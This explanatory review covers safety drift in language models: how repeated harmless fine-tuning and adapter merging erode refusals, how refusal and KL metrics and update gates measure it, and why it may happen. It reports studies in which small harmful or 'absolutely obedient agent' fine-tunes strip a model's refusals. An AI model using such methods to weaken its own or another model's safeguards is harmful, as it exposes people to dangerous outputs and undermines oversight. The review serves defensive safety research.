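# Safety drift under repeated fine-tuning and adapter merging, and the metric gates meant to stop it

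## Fine-tuning, adapters, merging and update gates

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a general model into a medical or legal assistant, teach it new facts, or change how it answers. Each round alters the same stored numbers that produce the rest of the model's behaviour, so it can have unintended effects. For example, models often decline fewer harmful requests even after fine-tuning on harmless material, and these losses can add up over repeated rounds. This is called safety drift. Some developers therefore use an update gate, a rule that measures each candidate update and accepts, shrinks, repairs or rejects it.

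### How refusals get into a model

A language model's weights, or parameters, are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. The model uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the training examples become more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

A model trained only on general text does not reliably refuse harmful requests, so developers fine-tune it to do so. In the simplest version, the training set pairs harmful requests with refusals and mixes these pairs with ordinary requests and answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusal pairs about 5% of the mix is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

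Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The grade is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a zero however helpful it is. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned either to comply or to refuse outright. GPT-5 can also give a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, which complicates measurement because such a model may refuse less often without being less safe.

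None of this creates a separate refusal module that later training could leave unchanged. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusals into open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and found that the method changes how the model computes a refusal. No method produced all three properties they wanted, one of which was refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components.

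### Adapters

Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, and it yields a complete new copy of the model for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. The original weight matrix $W_0$ stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$, and $A$ is $r \times k$. The adapter's rank is $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the adapter's contribution. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the original when training begins.

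A 4096 by 4096 matrix, an ordinary size in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. In a rank-16 adapter for that matrix, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, or 131,072 together, which is 0.8% of the full count. Training therefore has far fewer numbers to adjust and store, but the product $BA$ is still a 4096 by 4096 matrix and can change every entry of $W_0$. The rank restricts the pattern of the change but not its size, so a small adapter file can change the model's behaviour substantially.

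Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another. Later users often adapt more of the model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), for example, also put adapters on the feed-forward matrices.

### Two ways of merging

Merging an adapter means adding the product $BA$ to the original weights and storing the result as the new weights. The merged model runs exactly as fast as the original, and anyone who has kept $B$ and $A$ can undo the merge by subtracting their product. With more than one adapter, "merging" can mean two different procedures.

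In sequential fine-tuning, the developer trains an adapter, merges it, and trains the next one on the merged model:

$$W_k = W_{k-1} + \frac{\alpha}{r}B_kA_k$$

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) train rank-16 adapters on three tasks in turn. Each adapter adjusts the model as the earlier ones left it, so the order of the tasks can matter, and subtracting the first adapter at the end does not give the model that training on the later tasks alone would have produced.

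The alternative is to train every adapter on the same original model and add them up afterwards, usually with a weighting factor for each:

$$W = W_0 + \lambda_1\Delta_1 + \lambda_2\Delta_2$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the separately trained changes, which can be added in either order. Neither training run involved the combined model, so its behaviour is unknown until someone tests it. The same arithmetic works for whole models and can be used to repair safety drift. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for measuring and undoing such drift, takes the difference between a safety-trained model and its base and adds it to a model that has drifted.

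### Forgetting and drift

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a model trains on something new. In the classic demonstration, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small neural network the 17 sums that involve adding one, then the 17 that involve adding two. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and to zero by round 15.

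Forgetting happens because old and new behaviour share one set of weights, while the training objective covers only the new examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that mixes one old and one new behaviour. When supervised training uses only new data, the best-scoring model gives the old behaviour zero weight in the mixture, even though it could represent both. The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the earlier behaviour into later training.

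Language models rarely forget as completely as that small network did. Researchers now usually measure forgetting as a drop in average accuracy on tasks outside the training set. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety test sets among those tasks, on the grounds that fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour.

Safety drift is any change in safety behaviour that later updates cause. Much of it looks like forgetting. For example, 15 of the 16 harmless fine-tunes that Seth and colleagues tested lowered the refusal rate. But drift also includes changes that aren't forgetting, such as when a model starts refusing innocent questions after an update.

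### Three rates, and who assigns the labels

Three numbers describe this behaviour, each a share of a fixed list of test requests.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmful-output rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers with content judged harmful. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when no attack is involved. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model declines, usually measured on requests that only sound dangerous.

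The refusal rate and the harmful-output rate need not add up to 100%. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests, declines 150, gives harmful answers to 30, and gives vague or useless answers to the other 20. Its refusal rate is 75% and its harmful-output rate is 15%. If an update turns the 20 useless answers into competent ones, the harmful-output rate rises to 25% while the refusal rate stays at 75%. The over-refusal rate is needed alongside both, because a model that declines every request scores perfectly on the other two.

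Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most evaluators use a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify, to label them. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard model that labels whether a request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Their example of why harm and refusal need separate labels is the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. A correct answer and a mistaken refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so only the refusal label distinguishes them.

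A guard model's labels depend on its instructions. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model whose input contains a safety policy, harm categories and refusal criteria along with the conversation. It outputs a label of safe, controversial or unsafe, and for answers it also outputs whether the answering model refused. Strict mode counts controversial answers as unsafe, while loose mode counts them as safe. The same answers can therefore yield two harmful-output rates, so comparing model versions only makes sense if the guard model and its mode stay the same.

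Refusals are easier to label than harmful answers. When three people independently labelled the WildGuard test items, their agreement (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for harm in the answer. Guard models show a similar gap. In *RealGuard* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of about 91 out of 100 for detecting refusals and 81 for detecting harmful answers in strict mode.

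### KL divergence

The three rates require someone to decide what counts as a refusal or as harm. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, requires no such decision. It measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. For two models $p$ and $q$, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{y} p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

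where the sum runs over every possible text $y$. In practice both models respond to a prompt, and evaluators average the result over many prompts. The value is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give it in bits, natural logarithms in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

The order of $p$ and $q$ matters. Suppose the first token of an answer settles whether the model refuses. The reference model, against which the change is measured, refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.999, and the updated model refuses it with probability 0.9. Then KL(updated‖reference) is 0.53 bits, while KL(reference‖updated) is 0.14 bits. The first is an average over what the updated model writes, so it grows large when that model does things the reference almost never did. The second is an average over what the reference writes, where compliance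 hardly appears. Which direction is called "forward" and which "reverse" depends on the model an author treats as the target, so it is safer to write out the order. Chen and colleagues, for instance, take an ideal model for the task as the target. With that target, supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(ideal‖trained) and reinforcement learning minimises KL(trained‖ideal).

A further choice is the unit. KL per whole response compares the probabilities of complete answers, and KL per token averages over positions in the text. A chain rule, which *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives step by step, connects them. For responses of $H$ tokens,

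$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}_t\big] = H\cdot\mathrm{KL}_{\text{per token}}$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the two models' probabilities for token $t$, given the same text before it, and the expectation runs over texts from the model named first. A modest 0.05 bits per token is therefore 10 bits over a 200-token answer.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a change. In the earlier example, the updated model answers the request one time in ten. If the two models agree on every later token once the first is given, and responses run to 200 tokens, the 0.53 bits at the first position average out to 0.003 bits per token. A hundredfold rise in compliance, from 0.1% to 10%, would then be almost invisible next to harmless wording changes throughout the text.

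Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so every reported figure is an estimate from samples. The simplest method draws answers from $p$ and averages the log-ratio. Amini and colleagues point out that this estimate is noisy and can be negative, even though the true value never is. They propose computing the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled text. Like the simple estimate, theirs is correct on average, and it is never noisier.

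### The parts of an update gate

Any update gate combines five choices: a metric, a set of test prompts, a reference model, a budget, and an action on failure. The gate measures the change $f$ between the reference and the candidate model on the test prompts, and accepts the candidate if $f \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget.

The metric may be KL divergence, a fall in the refusal rate, or a rise in the harmful-output or over-refusal rate. The choice of test prompts matters as much as the choice of metric. A KL gate that runs only on cooking questions does not directly measure refusals, and even two sets of harmful requests can give very different results. Seth and colleagues found that one 8-billion-parameter model, after medical fine-tuning, refused 79.5% of the requests in one standard test set and 22.1% in another. A gate that requires a 70% refusal rate would pass this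 model on the first set but not on the second.

A gate can compare each updated model with either the original model or the latest accepted version. Comparing with the latest version allows slow decline. If each update may lower the refusal rate by two points, ten updates can lower it by twenty without the gate rejecting any of them. Comparing with the original prevents this, but intended changes then also count toward the allowed difference. Either reference may itself be unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's version of Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 52.1% of their harmful test requests before any fine-tuning, and a gate that only kept the model close to that starting point would preserve the fault.

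A loose budget lets damaging updates through, while a tight one blocks harmless updates, including some that only seem harmful because the measurement is noisy. When an update fails the gate, the simplest response is to reject it. With adapters, a developer can also shrink the update by multiplying $BA$ by a factor below one; *STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) tries this before rejecting. A developer can also repair the candidate, for example by training again with replay, and put it through the gate again.

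Deployed models need updates to add new facts and terminology and to reflect changed policies, as Hoy and Celik note. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) observes that a model which passed its safety tests at release may not be the same model a month later. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs, three harmless fine-tunes in a row raised Llama-3-8B's average harmful-output rate from 5.8% to 33.5%. Repeating the full set of release tests after every small update takes time and money, but skipping them means relying on results for a model that is no longer in use. A gate is a check that takes less of both, but it helps only if its metric responds to the changes that matter. The public evidence on whether metrics do so comes mostly from open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the figures may not carry over to the larger models behind commercial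 services.

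## How one harmless fine-tune weakens refusals

Much of the research on safety drift builds on experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, testing each model before and after on 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmful-output rate was the share of answers graded 5.

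The first experiments were deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning for five passes over ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-output rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%. The GPT-3.5 run cost less than $0.20, and the Llama run took five weight updates. Another set of ten examples, none of them harmful, taught the models to call themselves an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open their answers with a promise to comply. With that persona in the prompt, the harmful-output rate rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama.

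The most relevant result came from ordinary training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama.

| Harmless dataset | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
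|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request). After fine-tuning, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning got through more often than others, in both models and with every dataset. Replay helped only partly. Adding 250 refusal examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%.

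A filter for harmful training examples can't prevent this, because there are none to remove. Qi and colleagues guessed that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might work against harmlessness. Later researchers have proposed more specific mechanisms.

### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of their harmful requests. When they forced the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no refusal training, to start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful-output rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, because text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. When they instead gave the chat model the first five tokens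 of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

Safety training puts little pressure on the model to change its behaviour later in an answer. People write example refusals that decline from the start, so the model rarely practises stopping partway through a harmful answer, such as a bomb recipe. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument, in which gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error) leaves the model's behaviour at later positions in an answer close to the base model's.

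If refusals depend on a few early tokens, a small change to those tokens should remove them. Qi and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The rate of harmful outputs rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The early tokens changed the most.

They then tried to protect those tokens. Their method scales how strongly training raises each token's probability, using a weight

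$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model's probability for the token $y_t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model's, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was originally. A large $\beta_t$ makes it shrink sooner. Once training has made a token ten times as probable as before, the weight is 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$ but still 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

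The constraint worked well on Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised the harmful-output rate from 1.5% to 23.4%; with the constraint, it rose only to 3.2%. The summary-quality score was slightly lower with the constraint, at 50.1 against 51.7. For fine-tuning on harmless database queries, the constraint cut the harmful-output rate from 15.4% to 3.2%.

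In the same experiments, one model whose refusals had a stock opening kept refusing after fine-tuning, which is a problem for the account. Gemma-1.1-7B opened with "I am unable" for 96.7% of harmful requests, so its refusals looked as formulaic as Llama's. Yet ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum raised its harmful-output rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

Other results suggest that the first tokens do not account for all of the damage. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also found the largest shifts at the start of the answer, but excluding the first five tokens of every training response was not enough, because later tokens also contributed. How shallow refusals are also depends on the safety training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged order of training that suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions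 20 and 100.

The account also does not explain why training on chat summaries should make a model less likely to begin with "I cannot" when someone asks about malware. It explains only why refusals would be easy to undo. The obedient-agent experiment hints at an answer, because the effect of training on agreeable openings for harmless requests carried over to harmful ones. Alpaca's answers also go straight to the task, so the same carry-over is plausible there. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tracked a model's confidence in safety-related tokens as its refusals declined, but it cannot settle the harmless case because it mixed harmful examples into the training data.

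### Why random changes should be safe

The remaining explanations concern the weights. A fine-tune moves a model from one point to another in a space with one dimension per weight, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern of changes across all the weights. If only a few directions matter for refusals, a fine-tune on cooking recipes or maths problems should barely move the model along them.

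Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, turned this intuition into a null model, a baseline that shows what would happen if nothing special were going on. They treat the update as a step of length $\eta$ in a random direction among $n$ dimensions. For a small step $\Delta\theta$, the damage to safety behaviour is about

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

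The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how sharply the model's output probabilities on safety prompts change as the weights move in each direction. "Damage" means the KL divergence from the original model on those prompts, assuming the original behaved ideally. The average damage over random directions is $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the sensitivities in all directions. This average is tiny because $n$, the number of weights, is in the billions. If 1,000 directions out of 7 billion were sensitive, a random step would put about one seven-millionth of its squared length into them.

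Real fine-tuning does far more harm than the null model predicts. Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which 100 harmless examples were enough to break refusals, and others in which models held steady for a while and then failed abruptly. The damage also varied by task, and similarity between datasets did not predict how. Springer and colleagues also describe a pruning study in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% did little. This result seems to support the null model's premise that the sensitive part is small, but harmless training reliably damages that part, which contradicts the null model.

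Their explanation is that the path bends. A toy case with two weights makes the mechanism visible. Say that refusals depend only on $y$, and that the new task's training error is

$$L(x,y) = -x - cxy$$

At the starting point, $x = y = 0$, the error falls fastest along $x$ and changing $y$ has no effect, so the first step looks safe. Once $x$ has grown, increasing $y$ also reduces the error, so training starts to increase $y$ too. After a short time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $ct^2/2$. If the damage is $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, it is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$.

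Springer and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, the first step avoids them, and the curvature of the new task's training error bends the path back towards them. In the early stages, the damage then grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short run would multiply this minimum by 16. A check on the first update would detect almost no damage, which is why they argue that one-off projections away from the sensitive directions cannot protect a model for long.

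The experiments support the first condition more than the third. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and found that the sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far the finished update lies in those directions. Higher scores mostly went with more harmful answers under full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA adapters. They did not measure the bending because the calculation required too much compute. The overlap score can't show whether an update bent toward those directions, because it would look the same if the update had headed there from the first step.

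Springer and colleagues call the loss "structurally inevitable" when their conditions hold, but in their own results either the conditions did not always hold or the loss was not always visible. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after adapter training on either SAMSum or maths problems. Training on the same maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63.

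*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also casts doubt on whether safety has directions of its own. In five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, Ponkshe and colleagues took the difference between each safety-trained model and its base, extracted the strongest directions in it, and kept only the part of a new update that lay along them. These directions amplified the effects of both kinds of training they tested. Compared with random directions, training on maths improved maths more, and training on harmful answers did more harm. If the directions encoded safety, they should have mattered most for harmful training. When Ponkshe and colleagues instead removed them from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful answers, harmfulness and maths ability fell together.

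Springer and colleagues define their sensitive directions differently, so this does not directly refute them. But it suggests a simpler reason why the null model fails. If the directions that matter for refusals also matter for learning in general, useful training will move along them from the start, without its path having to bend toward them.

### Drift towards danger, one example at a time

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked a model's weights throughout training. They fine-tuned the model on 3,000 unsafe examples and used the difference from the original weights as a "danger direction". They got a "safety direction" by training the same model to prefer safe answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far it had moved along each direction at each step.

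In all six combinations of three models (7 to 8 billion parameters) and two datasets, the model kept moving in the danger direction and hardly moved in the safety direction. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, safety did not fall in proportion to this movement. As the distance along the danger direction rose from 0 to about 6, a safety score computed by another model fell from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a similar two-phase pattern, while Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca declined more evenly.

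Wang and colleagues built the danger direction by supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, the same procedure they then used on the harmless data. They built the safety direction with a different kind of training. Two supervised fine-tunes could have much in common, such as a new answer style, without sharing anything dangerous. Wang and colleagues did check that pushing a model along the danger direction makes it less safe, but this doesn't show which part of the direction is responsible.

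Their work on individual examples gives more practical evidence. For each training example, they calculated the update that a single step on it would cause and scored its risk as

$$\text{risk} = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m}{\lVert\Delta W_m\rVert},\; \hat V_{\text{danger},m}-\hat V_{\text{safety},m}\right\rangle$$

The sum runs over the adapted weight matrices $m$, $\Delta W_m$ is the example's update to matrix $m$, and the hats mark directions scaled to length 1. A high score means that the example pushes the model more towards danger than towards safety. The researchers formed five groups of 1,000 examples, ordered by score, and fine-tuned a fresh model on each. On Dolly, Qwen3-8B's harmful-output rate was 71.3% after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after the least risky. On Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B's rates were 65.8% and 0.4%. Scores computed on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen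 also separated riskier from safer examples for the 32-billion-parameter version, though the gap was smaller, at 28.9% against 2.0%. Harmless content is therefore a poor guide to risk, because one harmless selection from a dataset can leave refusals nearly intact while another removes most of them.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar inequality with a cruder measure in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). They ranked Dolly's examples by gradient size, roughly how much each one changes the weights, and fine-tuned on 3,000 at a time. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients gave Qwen2.5-7B a harmful-output rate of 18.4%, against 5.8% for examples near the median and 12.7% for a random choice. For Llama-3.1-8B the rates were 15.1%, 4.9% and 9.8%.

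Many of the examples that produced large updates were short-answer tasks, such as classification. A chat model that would naturally write a paragraph has to change a lot to give a one-word reply. The two sets of results conflict here, because Wang and colleagues warn that short answers tend to produce large updates without always doing more harm, so they scale every update to the same length. Without that correction, their ranking for Qwen3-8B failed. The group ranked riskiest had a harmful-output rate of 13.1%, while the middle group had a rate of 41.3%. Update size may be a useful warning in some settings, but it isn't enough on its own to identify dangerous examples.

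They also disagree about where fine-tuning moves the model. Bach and colleagues think it moves the model back towards the pretrained version, which existed before safety training. In their tests, models trained on examples with large gradients did produce outputs closer to that version's. The evidence from the weights is weaker, because an example's gradient size correlated only modestly (0.18 to 0.41) with how directly the gradient pointed back to the pretrained weights, and only in the final layer. Both groups could be partly right, since a pretrained model also complies with many harmful requests.

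### Ordinary forgetting

Perhaps refusals need no mechanism of their own, and their loss is just catastrophic forgetting. On this view the cause is gradient interference, which occurs when the change that helps the new task hurts an old one. After one small training step of size $\eta$, the error on the safety task changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{safety}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safety}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}}$$

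Each gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction that raises that task's error fastest. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the safety error goes up.

If fine-tuning weakens refusals through ordinary forgetting, remedies for forgetting should protect them. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested several on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Plain fine-tuning on Dolly gave a harmful-output rate of 15.96%. Replaying safety examples cut it to 4.81%. A-GEM, which keeps each update from opposing the gradient on stored safety examples, cut it to 0.58%, but the model's instruction-following score also fell from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10.

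Replay's success is weak evidence about why refusals weaken, because training on refusals should help whatever caused their loss. A-GEM's result is stronger evidence, since the method acts on gradient conflict itself. But A-GEM checks for conflict at every step, so it would also correct a training path that gradually bends towards sensitive directions. Its result therefore fits direct interference and Springer and colleagues' account about equally well.

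Refusals seem unusually fragile. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the harmful-output rate of an instruction-trained Llama 3 model to 75.4%. Two other skills the models had acquired, including answering science questions, declined much less. This is consistent with interference, which can affect one behaviour more than another, but calling the loss "forgetting" doesn't explain why refusals were affected more.

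In June 2026 an independent writer, a self-described outsider to the field, argued for interference and tested the idea on a toy model. He trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on an ordinary skill and a refusal, then on something unrelated. In three nearly identical runs, the refusal disappeared at steps 210, 300 and 2,000. The runs were much more alike internally, where the model's margin in favor of refusing over complying shrank smoothly from the start, halving every 40 to 150 steps.

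Three runs of a toy model are not much evidence, and he noticed the smooth decline only afterwards. The ordinary skill also failed within 20 steps, long before the refusal did, which is the opposite of what happened to Llama 3. Still, the difference between the smooth decline in the margin and the erratic collapse deserves attention, because Wang and colleagues saw something similar in real models, with a long approach before a sudden drop. A refusal test records only whether the model refused, so it can give the same result twice even if the model has moved much closer to complying in between.

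### How much is bad tuning?

Kim and colleagues object, more basically, that many of the losses come from poor training settings and that careful developers could avoid most of them. The main settings are the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the number of examples averaged into each update. Large updates based on few examples make training erratic.

By adjusting these settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, they cut the harmful-output rate after fine-tuning on Dolly from 15.96% to 4.62%. The instruction-following score rose from 4.46 to 4.89, so the safer model had not simply learned less. On Alpaca, the harmful-output rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, with a small drop in the instruction-following score. Keeping a running average of the weights, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the harmful-output rate further, to 2.70% on Dolly and 3.08% on Alpaca.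 They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, but scores from a GPT-4o judge moved in the same direction.

They also added random noise to the weights. As the noise increased, refusals disappeared while general ability declined only slowly. The null model is therefore reassuring only for small random changes.

Qi and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a higher learning rate and smaller batches made the damage worse. But their main Llama results came from the recommended settings, and harmful outputs still rose to between 12% and 19%. Kim and colleagues' best settings also still left many harmful outputs. When models were fine-tuned on Dolly, these settings reduced the rate from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for a 3-billion-parameter Phi model. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests designed to get around refusals, they reduced Llama's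 rate only from 57.50% to 48.85%.

The data can matter as much as the settings. Fine-tuning Llama on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another general instruction dataset, left it with a harmful-output rate of zero. Kim and colleagues argue convincingly that harmless fine-tuning doesn't always damage refusals. Their argument that poor settings are the root cause is less convincing, because smaller and steadier steps would reduce the damage under any of the other explanations.

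### What would tell the explanations apart

These accounts overlap, and more than one may be true of the same model, but some of their predictions differ, especially about the start of training. If an update conflicts with refusals from the first step, the damage grows with the square of training time, according to Springer and colleagues' analysis. If the path has to bend first, the damage should grow with the fourth power. Over a short enough run, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 4 in the first case and by 16 in the second. Refusal rates are too coarse to show this difference, so a test would have to track the probability of refusing at every step.

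In Wang and colleagues' curves, movement in the danger direction was fast at first and slowed later, whereas under the curvature account it should start slowly and speed up. This is only mild evidence against that account, because their danger direction is not the same as Springer and colleagues' sensitive directions. Running both measurements on one model would be much more informative, as would comparing the danger direction with a control direction from a supervised fine-tune on equally long, harmless answers. If a model drifts just as far in the control direction, "danger" is the wrong name for the original direction.

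A different experiment could test the first-tokens account by giving a model the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, both before and after a harmless fine-tune. If fine-tuning changes only the opening, both versions should continue the answer equally often. If the fine-tuned version continues more often, fine-tuning has also changed how the model behaves after the opening. Qi and colleagues have partial evidence for their account. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings, and harmless fine-tuning then weakened its refusals less. But the extra safety training might have strengthened refusals in other ways.

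To test whether refusals are forgotten like any other learned behavior, researchers could teach a model a neutral habit, such as starting every answer about birds with a fixed phrase, using the same number of examples and an equally short opening. If fine-tuning erased that habit as quickly as it erases refusals, the fragility of refusals would come from how developers teach them rather than from their connection with safety. To study the role of training settings, researchers need to compare models that have learned the new task equally well. Otherwise, a low learning rate can look safe simply because the model has learned too little.

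## An experiment with three fine-tunes in a row

Developers often adapt the same model more than once, so they need to know whether the damage from each fine-tune adds up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this in October 2026 by fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, which the model went through three times. They merged each rank-16 adapter into the model before training the next, and ran the tasks in all six orders.

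Before the first fine-tune and after each one, they gave the model 240 non-copyright requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A guard model made for HarmBench labelled each answer as harmful or not.

### Drift without protection

In the first set of runs, nothing protected the models' refusals. The table shows the harmful-output rate at the start and after each task.

| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
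|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 52.1% → 59.2% → 72.5% → 76.2% | 5.8% → 30.4% → 30.4% → 43.3% |
| Code, science, summaries | 52.1% → 59.2% → 75.0% → 73.8% | 5.8% → 30.4% → 34.6% → 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science | 52.1% → 68.3% → 66.2% → 74.6% | 5.8% → 28.7% → 30.4% → 52.1% |
| Summaries, science, code | 52.1% → 68.3% → 75.8% → 67.1% | 5.8% → 28.7% → 38.8% → 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 52.1% → 65.4% → 62.5% → 62.5% | 5.8% → 10.4% → 22.1% → 27.9% |
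| Science, summaries, code | 52.1% → 65.4% → 72.9% → 57.9% | 5.8% → 10.4% → 22.1% → 19.6% |

All twelve sequences ended with a higher rate than they started with. On average, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

In the first row, the original Llama model gave 14 harmful answers to the 240 requests. It gave 73 after the code fine-tune, still 73 after the summaries, and 104 after the science questions. With the fine-tunes in the same order, Mistral's rate rose at all three steps.

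The damage added up, but most of it came from the first fine-tune. Averaged over the six task orders, Llama's rate rose by about 17 points in the first step, 7 in the second and 4 in the third. Mistral's rose by 12 and 7 points, then fell by 2. The experiment stopped at three tasks, so it can't show whether the rates would have levelled off.

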